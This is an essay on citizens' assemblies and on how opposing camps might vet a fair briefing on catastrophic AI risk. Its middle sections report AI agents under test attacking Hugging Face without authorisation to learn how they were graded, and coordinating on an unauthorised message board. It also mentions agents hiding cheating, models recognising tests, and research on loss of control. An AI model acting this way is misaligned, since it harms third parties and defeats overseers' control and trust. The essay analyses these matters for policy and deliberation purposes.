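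Other company projects have given participants more control over the content. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for an AI system to follow and rated each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and, according to Ovadya and colleagues, used one clause in training a model it released. Participants who write the statements themselves can raise a danger that the sponsor left out, but they may have very little information when they do. Also, a principle for how a model should behave cannot settle whether anyone should build it.

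### Public services and "high risk" AI

Participants in a deliberative poll in Norway considered three uses of AI in the public sector: deciding where to settle refugees, matching unemployed people with job programmes, and granting parole. The study, which appears in the Stanford Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law's *Science and Technology*, found that participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions as they learned about the cases. It had a control group, so news coverage is unlikely to explain the change.

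These decisions can ruin a person's life, and a parole system that makes mistakes can lead to someone's death. But courts and agencies already cause and measure these harms, so a reviewer could compare the machine's error rate with that of human officials. A critic and a supporter could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether a prisoner has a right to a human judge. There are no such figures for an AI catastrophe, because one has never happened.

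In 2023, the Center for New Democratic Processes, a nonprofit in Minnesota, brought together about 40 people for the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. The title is not evidence that participants discussed extinction, because "high risk" in AI policy usually describes systems that affect people's safety or rights in areas such as hiring, credit and medical care, which is how European law uses the term. An organiser who wants to discuss catastrophe should probably avoid the phrase, because some stakeholders will think it means biased decisions and others will think it means extinction.

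The People's Panel on AI came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. In the autumn of 2023, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI. The campaign group Connected by Data arranged for 11 members of the public, chosen by lot, to attend talks at fringe events in London and give their own verdict. They heard many speakers in public instead of relying mainly on one approved text, so there was less for a committee to approve or block. The balance of views they heard depended on which speakers the fringe organisers had invited and which talks the panel attended. This approach may be easier to arrange than a vetted packet when the parties disagree about a danger, but it leaves members to work out which speakers have good evidence. A panel of 11 is also too small to show much about what the wider public would conclude.

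### A reviewed briefing that mentions uncontrollable AI

Of the four exercises in the table, only the University of Maryland survey used a reviewed text that clearly raised catastrophic risk. Its 1,202 respondents spent about 20 minutes reading background and arguments on a screen and answering questions. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate had checked that the briefing was accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest in use.

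*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) includes the full text given to respondents. Respondents read that people with bad intentions might use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. They also read that some experts fear highly intelligent and autonomous systems that people could not control and that might cause "massive harm", while other experts consider these concerns "exaggerated and an overreaction".

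The drafters avoided the worst mistakes. They attributed both opinions to experts, and neither opinion appears as a fact. But each camp would have grounds for complaint:

| Feature of the text | Who might object |
|---|---|
| The drafters call the concerns "long term or hypothetical" in their own voice | People who think that the danger could arrive within a few years |
| The fear of uncontrollable AI gets 53 words and the reply gets 10 | Sceptics |
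| The sceptics' reasons do not appear | Sceptics, and any reader who wants to judge the dispute |
| The text gives no reason why an autonomous system would become dangerous | People who fear such systems |
| The text does not say how many experts hold each view | Whichever camp is larger |

The survey's footnotes support many of its other claims but cite no source for either opinion. Readers learn little more than that experts disagree. Koehler's experiments on false balance showed that this can make experts seem more evenly split than they are, or can hide a real even split. The passage is about as much as two opposed reviewers could accept without examining the underlying evidence.

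The drafters also promised to return to the long-term concerns, but the rest of the questionnaire does not cover uncontrollable AI. Perhaps they cut a proposal and forgot to delete the sentence announcing it. The remaining proposals deal with testing and auditing AI that makes decisions about people, disclosing training data, labelling or banning "deepfakes" (realistic fake images and recordings), and a treaty against weapons that fire without human approval. The treaty, which 74% of respondents supported, is the closest substitute for a proposal on uncontrollable AI, but the main arguments about it concerned civilian casualties and military advantage, not AI escaping human control.

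The briefing seems much stronger on narrower questions. Respondents rated five arguments for and five against a proposal that new decision-making AI must pass tests by the government, or by an independent body the government has verified, before general use. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. In the end, 79% supported the proposal. The ratings suggest that the drafters did not deliberately write a weak case for opponents.

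They still wrote the two sides differently. Three of the five arguments in favour describe a particular kind of harm that AI has already done, such as a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. None of the five arguments against describes a case where regulation did damage. Readers tend to find concrete examples persuasive, so this could explain part of the gap between the ratings. On catastrophic risk, the advantage might be reversed, because critics of the warnings could point out that no such event has happened, while the worried side would have only scenarios and test results.

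The survey did not ask for opinions on the proposals before the briefing, so it cannot show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Respondents also did not discuss the subject, and they could not question an expert, for example about why the experts disagreed on uncontrollable AI.

So far, public deliberations on AI have mainly covered questions on which stakeholders dispute rules. Other Stanford exercises fit this pattern, including one in Taiwan on using AI to improve the reliability of information (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*). None of the deliberative polls described here asked participants to choose a policy on loss of control or extinction. Their organisers' experience with reviewers is useful evidence about how to vet briefing materials on AI products or laws, but much weaker evidence about whether people who disagree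 about catastrophic risk could jointly approve such materials.

### Proposals for assemblies on the pace of AI

Several people now want the public to deliberate on that larger subject. In June 2023, the political scientist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, called for a worldwide process in which randomly selected citizens would help govern AI (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published by *Fortune*). In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). It would represent all of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

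On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters leave only when they stop trusting the others. Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe.

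Whether the situation is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 points to each country, racing ahead alone is worth 12 if all goes well, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If racing alone has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, its average value is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, so a country that trusts its rival would prefer to slow down. If the chance is 1%, the average value is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88, and the country would race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

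The figures are invented, but they show that the comparison depends on a disputed empirical premise. A reviewer who considers catastrophe very unlikely would have good reason to reject a packet that presented the stag hunt as neutral background. The drafters could instead attribute the comparison to Landemore and Tang and explain what a reader would have to believe about the danger for it to hold.

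Landemore and Tang also argue that outside evaluators are not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. But the companies would engage these evaluators and define the levels of risk they test for, so a rival company or government might not believe the findings. The same objection would apply to an assembly's packet if it relied heavily on those findings. The companies hold much of the best evidence about new AI systems. Participants would need some of that evidence, and choosing them by lot would not make it independent.

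Time is another difficulty. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that the ideal would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and perhaps local referendums, but that there may not be enough time. South Korea's three months were too short even with only two sides and one language. A global packet would need translation as well as review, and reviewers would have to check that words such as "control" and "risk" meant the same thing in each language. Organisers short of time would be tempted to rush this stage.

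The Citizens' Track on AI is a broader campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance. It combines worldwide deliberation with community assemblies on local decisions about AI. In September 2026, the campaign arranged workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to develop a toolkit for the community assemblies. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly among the campaign's supporters.

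According to a summary of the campaign's white paper, published by the Social Science Research Council, evidence about AI often lags behind its effects and fails to represent much of the world's population. If so, briefing materials drawn only from published research could be accurate and still leave out what has happened to people whom researchers rarely study. Testimony from communities could fill part of that gap, although reviewers would need a way to check it. It would help less with a future catastrophe, which nobody has experienced.

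A toolkit would also need someone to maintain its evidence. If each community assembly wrote its own packet, few could afford a committee of opposing experts. Sharing one central text would make careful review affordable, but any slant in it would spread to every assembly. A sensible compromise might be a shared core on how AI works and where experts disagree, with a local supplement.

An earlier report, Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five possible designs, including one in which citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. The assembly would then start from a text that specialists had already written and checked. Somebody would still have to shorten it for ordinary readers, and the IPCC's experience suggests that the disputes would be over the shortened version.

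*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a set of citizen juries on advanced AI, including one for safety, with a public record of every hearing, vote and expert brief. Language models would translate the evidence for members and look for counterarguments the experts had not mentioned. An open record would make it much easier for outsiders to find mistakes, but possibly only after the jury had voted. The record would therefore work best if the organiser published each brief some weeks before the hearing.

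Assemblies may be easier to brief for some tasks than for others. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, or review afterwards whether an institution had acted legitimately. Participants could discuss whether a government should be able to shut down a data centre, and who should have to approve it, without first agreeing on how likely such an emergency is. But the briefing would still have to describe the emergency, and people who disagree about the danger would have to agree on which scenarios are realistic enough to include.

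## Whether a vetted packet on catastrophic AI risk is possible

An organiser who put catastrophic AI risk on the agenda would need reviewers who disagree about whether the danger is real. Four broad positions have prominent supporters, whose recent statements overlap more than one might expect. Some well-informed people hold none of the four.

### The positions

Campaigners for a halt expect disaster unless governments stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 400 lawmakers, warns on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that such a system could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a method to control it, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. The group wants a worldwide prohibition. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) instead asks for international limits that last until research on alignment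 (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) catches up.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers the danger uncertain but serious enough to act on. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argued that disagreement among researchers shows great uncertainty, which alone justifies more research when so much is at stake. He was more urgent in September 2026, telling governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that they faced an unprecedented threat and that AI companies had no convincing technical solution.

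Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and revised parts of it after AI agents broke out of company tests in 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now share safety researchers' sense of urgency. But they reject the assumption that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to build defences against specific threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

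James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, considers catastrophic AI risk a distraction. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that talk of a future catastrophe makes AI companies look like indispensable guardians and draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements software dictates. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) also suspect that company leaders' warnings may be self-serving, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. These two views are consistent, because people can profit from warning about a real danger.

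Other people would not feel represented by any of these four camps. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026), a veteran of research on human-level AI, calls the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" and is equally scornful of the recent proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down AI development. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate risk of extinction but argues that never building superintelligence would be worse. An organiser who invited only the four camps would probably leave that argument out of the packet.

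### What the parties dispute

An incident from July 2026 helps separate the disagreements. AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), independent investigators counted roughly 700 attacking agents over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

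| Matter in dispute | Example | What a committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observed facts | How many agents took part in the attack | Settle it, if the company discloses enough |
| What the facts imply | Whether the attack was an early sign of permanent loss of control or an ordinary security failure | Agree on a list of interpretations and the reasons for each |
| Who counts as an expert | Whether to ask AI safety researchers, security engineers or social scientists | Report the views of each group separately |
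| Whether the subject belongs in the packet | Whether a session on extinction takes time from surveillance at work | Record the objection, because the organiser has already decided |

Even the facts available to a packet committee depend on what a company lets people see. The committee could cite the figure of 700, for example, but could not check it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI and examines events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI could redact the findings, though the investigators report that, apart from the cases they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

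The vocabulary is also disputed. Forlini's headline includes the word "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) criticises as an unhelpful comparison with humans that obscures important issues. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had "escaped". A drafter could avoid both words by writing that the agents attacked another company without authorisation, which describes the same event without implying anything about what the software wanted.

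Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers and security specialists largely disagree about what the attack means. The safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while the security specialists mostly see a company that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research.

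A careful review of the evidence helps with this question but doesn't settle it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of the authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence as a whole.

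That phrase could easily mislead participants, because it sounds like "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues use it to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and explicitly not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. A sceptic could reasonably call this thin evidence for a drastic policy. A campaigner could reply, as Uuk and colleagues point out, that nobody can responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so strong evidence may be unobtainable even if the danger is real.

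Choosing the most eminent experts would not settle the matter either. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing. In 2023, Bengio and Hinton signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, publicly disagreed.

No wording can settle the last dispute in the table. Someone who thinks that discussing extinction serves the companies will object to the page however well it is written. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the opposite complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. It objects to the category of "speculative risk" because policymakers can then treat those risks as a lower priority. The organiser cannot satisfy both sides, but can state on the first page that the choice of subject was the organiser's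 own and that some reviewers opposed it.

### The International AI Safety Report as a base text

A committee that started from an existing scientific review would have less to write and less to fight over. The obvious candidate is the report that governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, now in its second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they reviewed it:

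1. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
2. A combined draft went to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The panel's members were nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.
3. The writers considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate.

Under this advice-only rule, the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers kept full discretion over the content, so governments could not delete sentences, as they can from the IPCC's summaries. But nobody outside the writing team had to agree to the text, so an organiser who used it could not tell participants that the opposing camps had approved it.

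The list of contributors is fairly broad. Kapoor belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Hinton. The companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list has two conspicuous gaps. The United States, where most of those companies are based, is not listed as nominating a panel member, and ControlAI is not among the 30 or so civil society reviewers.

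The report's scope would cause more trouble. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This was sensible because uncertainty is greatest there and other bodies cover the rest, but to O'Sullivan it would look like a good example of future dangers displacing present ones.

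In July 2026, a UN scientific panel released a newer, broader text, a preliminary report that covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). However, Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. A sceptic could fairly ask why one of the best-known advocates of a particular position leads both texts that might serve as neutral background.

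The Safety Report's treatment of loss of control is careful and would save a committee a lot of work. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the question into three parts: whether AI systems will have the necessary abilities, whether they will tend to use them against people's intentions, and whether people will deploy them where they can do serious harm. It also gives the sceptics' reasons, which the University of Maryland's briefing left out. Some sceptics argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

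The Safety Report refers to "some experts" and "others" without indicating how many hold each view. It cites six works for the opinion that extinction is plausible and four for the opinion that it is not, but these counts don't show how expert opinion is divided. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains why such figures are missing: the Safety Report brings evidence together, but no established body exists to form a scientific consensus on AI policy. IPCC reports, by contrast, express uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to numerical ranges.

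The writers also summarize the dispute by concluding that loss of control is a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is very close to Bengio's own position, though it sounds like a neutral midpoint. Neither people who expect disaster without a halt nor people who find such scenarios implausible regard the likelihood as all that uncertain. A committee that adopted the sentence as common ground would be presenting one party's conclusion as background.

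### One paragraph, three drafts

Suppose that a committee has one member from each of the four camps and has to approve a short paragraph on loss of control. Under mutual vetoes, where anyone can delete anything, it might end up with this:

> AI systems do not always act as their developers intend. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company's computer systems without permission during a test. Experts disagree about what such events mean for the future. Developers should take care to keep their systems under control.

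Each member had a reason for cutting something. The member who wants a halt deleted a sentence about known precautions because it might reassure readers. The member who sees AI as a normal technology deleted a description of the attack as a warning sign, and the member who considers the subject a distraction deleted every mention of extinction. All four can sign the remaining 45 words, but a participant who read only this paragraph would not learn why anyone had organised the event.

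If each camp writes its own case, the result might be:

> *For a halt:* Before 2030, companies could build AI more powerful than any country. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and it could kill everyone. Governments should prohibit it everywhere.
>
> *For urgent precautions:* Nobody can rule out a catastrophe. AI agents have already disobeyed instructions and hidden their cheating. If we wait for proof, it may be too late to act.
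>
> *For treating AI as a normal technology:* July's attack succeeded because OpenAI neglected known precautions. Better controls, legal liability and defences against specific threats can keep such risks manageable.
>
> *For attention to present harms:* Stories about extinction make AI companies look important. They distract us from the workers whom software already monitors and controls.

This is much more informative and interesting, but the four statements barely respond to each other. A reader could not tell, for example, whether the member who favors a halt accepts that known precautions would have stopped July's attack. Four boxes of equal size could also suggest that experts divide into four equal groups, and Koehler's experiments on false balance give reason to take this risk seriously.

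With an agreed text and recorded dissent, the paragraph might read:

> In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, over six days. Known control methods would have prevented the attack. Some specialists fear that people could permanently lose control of much more capable systems, and that this could end in human extinction. Whether it could happen depends on what future systems can do, whether they tend to act against people's wishes, and what access people give them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. The member for a halt objects that the previous sentence understates the danger, because nobody has shown how to control a system more capable than people, and methods that would have stopped July's agents may not stop their successors. The normal-technology member objects that an agent outside its developer's control would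 still need a way to cause a catastrophe, and that people can build defences against each way. The present-harms member objects that this page should be about people whom AI harms now, and that fear of extinction helps the companies that spread it.

| What a reader learns | Mutual vetoes | Separate cases | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large the attack was | No | No | Yes |
| That some people fear extinction | No | Yes | Yes |
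| Why they fear it, and why others doubt it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which statements all four camps accept | Yes, but they contain little | No | Yes |
| Where exactly the camps part | No | Only by guessing | Yes |

The last draft is more than three times as long as the first, and 20 such pages would exhaust most readers. Its common text also seems to lean towards urgent precautions, since the member for that view has not objected to anything. As a simple check, an organiser could look for any party that never needs a footnote and review the sentences that everyone else footnotes.

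### The case that a fair account is possible

People who disagree deeply about AI have already written something like the third draft. In late 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint text by Narayanan, Kapoor, Nicholas Carlini and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The text lists 11 points of agreement and notes remaining differences under many of them. Carlini, who belonged to neither group, based the first draft on conversations with both. The others then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

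From the section on alignment, for example, a reader learns in a few sentences that the two sides agree about present systems and disagree about future ones. All the authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to help manage the consequences, while the forecasters expect those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

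Conditional statements were especially useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to match the best humans at virtually everything soon, but they agreed that if it did so within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. People who assign very different probabilities to an event can often agree on what would follow from it, so a packet could state many claims about catastrophe as conditionals.

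In the joint text, the two sides agreed on an accurate description of their disagreement, which is all that a packet committee needs. The text does not take a position midway between their views. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, in a guide to their position published in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

This is encouraging evidence, but the conditions were easy. The authors chose to cooperate, picked their own topics and mostly discussed the next few years, on which they had found they disagreed surprisingly little. Nobody planned to measure which side readers took. No author argued that the subject was a distraction, and the text was written for readers who know something about AI research. A committee would have to do the same job in plainer language, and its members would have less in common and more at stake.

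### The case that the invitation list decides

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the organiser determines the result by choosing who signs. Consider three possible committees:

- ControlAI, Bengio and Kapoor would probably produce a packet about how strictly governments should control a risk that all three take seriously.
- Kapoor, O'Sullivan and Goertzel might produce one about whether fears of extinction deserve the attention they get.
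- ControlAI and wolajacy would produce one about whether the benefits of superintelligence could ever justify a danger that both accept.

Each committee could unanimously approve an accurate packet. But participants given different packets would spend the weekend on different questions and quite possibly reach different conclusions. Readers could not tell this from the approved text, because the people who would have objected were not on the committee that approved it.

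The four camps in the drafting example have the same problem, since none of them argues for building more powerful AI faster. Participants would see opinions ranging from a ban to better safety rules, and might assume that no reasonable person wants to speed up. An organiser could add a fifth member to represent that view, but someone could then ask for a sixth to represent another.

To make the choice less arbitrary, the organiser could publish the list of positions before drafting begins and give outsiders two weeks to name one that is missing. The organiser could also ask each party, "Who disagrees with you and isn't here?" If several rivals independently name the same absentee, the organiser has a strong reason to invite them. The packet should also identify anyone who declined, since participants would otherwise assume the missing view has no supporters.

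The two arguments concern different things, and both are largely right. A committee can vouch that a text fairly describes its members' disagreements, but not that its members represent every view worth hearing. An organiser who calls a packet on catastrophic AI risk "balanced" is therefore claiming more than the committee's signatures support. The organiser could defend a narrower claim, such as "These five groups agree that this page states their disagreement fairly."

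### A veto over one's own case only

Each party could have the final say over how the packet states its own view, rather than a veto over what the others say. An independent referee would check the facts for all of them. No party could then keep extinction out of the packet by refusing to discuss it, or keep out the argument that fear of extinction helps AI companies.

A party's view may consist largely of claims about its opponents. O'Sullivan's argument depends on what AI companies gain from frightening people, and under this rule Bengio could not delete that argument. A short right of reply would help, and the referee could add relevant facts, such as that Bengio works at a university and in research organisations and does not run one of the companies racing to build these systems.

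Other claims look like facts but concern systems that don't yet exist. A referee could not confirm ControlAI's statement that no method exists to control a superintelligent AI, because nobody has such a system to test a method on. "Nobody has demonstrated a method" would be easier to check and barely weaken the campaigners' argument. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan could keep the claim that known methods would have prevented July's attack, provided they named the methods.

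Two recent reviews show how such wording can create an apparent contradiction. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly identify test questions as tests, an ability known as situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues judge that the evidence weighs slightly against situational awareness. The most rigorous study they reviewed found evidence against it, and the two studies with positive results did not distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text. Both groups could be right, because Bengio and colleagues define the ability by a model's visible behaviour, while Uuk and colleagues ask whether a deeper property lies behind that behaviour. A referee could resolve the contradiction by asking drafters to describe the behaviour, for example "some models have written that a task looked like a test".

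Finding a referee would be harder than defining the job. The review by Uuk and colleagues has six authors, three of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, whose executive director has endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Their lukewarm verdict suggests that they did not let this determine their findings, but a sceptical party might still reject them. In South Korea, the opponents of the reactors refused to let specialists check their arguments. One solution is to follow commercial arbitration, where each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. With four or five parties, the organiser could instead propose ten names and let each party strike out one.

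The referee would also need better access than packet committees usually have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR, the research institute where two of the July investigators work, for AI companies to record incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation. If this became routine, a referee could rely on published findings instead of negotiating with a company for each figure.

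Under narrow rights, no party approves the whole packet, so a sceptical participant loses the assurance that a trusted group has accepted the other side's pages too. The organiser also keeps control of headings, page order and the number of pages for each view. At the end, the organiser could ask each party separately whether the packet states that party's view fairly and whether the packet as a whole is fair, and print the answers. A "no" to the second question would be awkward but would not block the packet.

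For this subject the cost is probably worth paying, because so few important sentences would survive mutual vetoes.

### When the facts change after approval

Early reports of the July attack suggested that one or two agents were responsible. On 26 August, the independent investigators published their count of roughly 700. A committee that had approved its packet in early August for a September event would have sent participants a figure too low by a factor of at least 350.

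Scientific reviews also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and judged that AI agents could not operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. Their report appeared in February, and in July hundreds of agents kept up an attack for six days. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so the attack does not refute the judgement. But a packet that includes the judgement would now have to mention the attack too.

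The report's own writers have had to deal with this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, issued a short update on capabilities in October of that year, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) followed in November with one on safeguards and risk management. A packet committee has much less time and could not reconvene for every news story. It could instead agree on rules for late changes before it approves anything:

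- The referee may correct a number, date or name at any time.
- If a new fact affects the argument, every party may add up to 50 words to its own case within three days.
- Nobody may reopen the headings, the options or the survey questions.
- In the last week, all changes go on a single sheet that moderators hand out and give the groups time to read.

Without the word limit, a party could use a small correction as an excuse to rewrite its chapter, as the opponents of the Korean reactors did after reading the other side's. Giving every party the same right also keeps an AI company from gaining much by publishing good news just before the event. Three days is short for a small organisation, so the organiser should ask each party to name someone who will be available.

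Corrections should show the old text as well as the new. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes this argument about OpenAI's account, which changed several times over the summer. Changing an account is not a sign of failure, but doing so silently would hide what people knew and when. Seeing "one or two" struck out and "roughly 700" written beside it would also help participants judge how far to trust early reports.

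The parties' views also change. A packet that based its account of the normal-technology position on the April 2025 essay would attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor a confidence in companies' precautions that they no longer have. Narrow approval rights would let them correct this themselves.

### Asking only about values and acceptable risk

An organiser could try to avoid the dispute about how dangerous AI is by asking participants what risk would be acceptable and leaving others to estimate the risk. This fits Fishkin's view that experts should supply the evidence and the public should choose the goals. It also suits the part of the argument between ControlAI and wolajacy, who both think that superintelligence might kill everyone and disagree mainly about whether anything could be worth that chance.

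The difficulty comes when ministers apply the participants' decision. Suppose participants decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. A minister who believes the chance is 1 in 100 would have to stop the technology, while one who believes it is 1 in a million could let it continue. Both could claim the public's support, and the argument the committee avoided would start again without the participants.

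Small probabilities are also hard to discuss. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year sounds minor, but over 50 years it adds up to about 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The packet would have to explain this, and the choice between the yearly figure and the 50-year figure could easily affect people's answers. Some parties would reject the question. A campaigner for a halt might say that nobody has the right to accept a risk of extinction for everyone else, and O'Sullivan might say that naming any figure makes a speculative danger look measured.

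Conditional questions would avoid some of these problems. Participants could say which policy they would support if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The answers would show the level at which a majority switches from permission to a ban, and governments could use that result whatever they came to believe about the danger. The committee would only have to agree that the list included the levels its members thought realistic, not which level was correct.

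Participants could also decide whether a company should have to show that a powerful new system is safe before building it, or a government should have to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. This question is about values and applies to software that monitors warehouse workers as well as to superintelligence, so even people who consider extinction a distraction might want it in the packet. But participants could not guess some of the consequences of their answer. If researchers cannot responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, a company might never be able to prove that its system is safe, in which case requiring proof would amount to a ban. The packet would have to explain this, and the parties would have to agree on the explanation.
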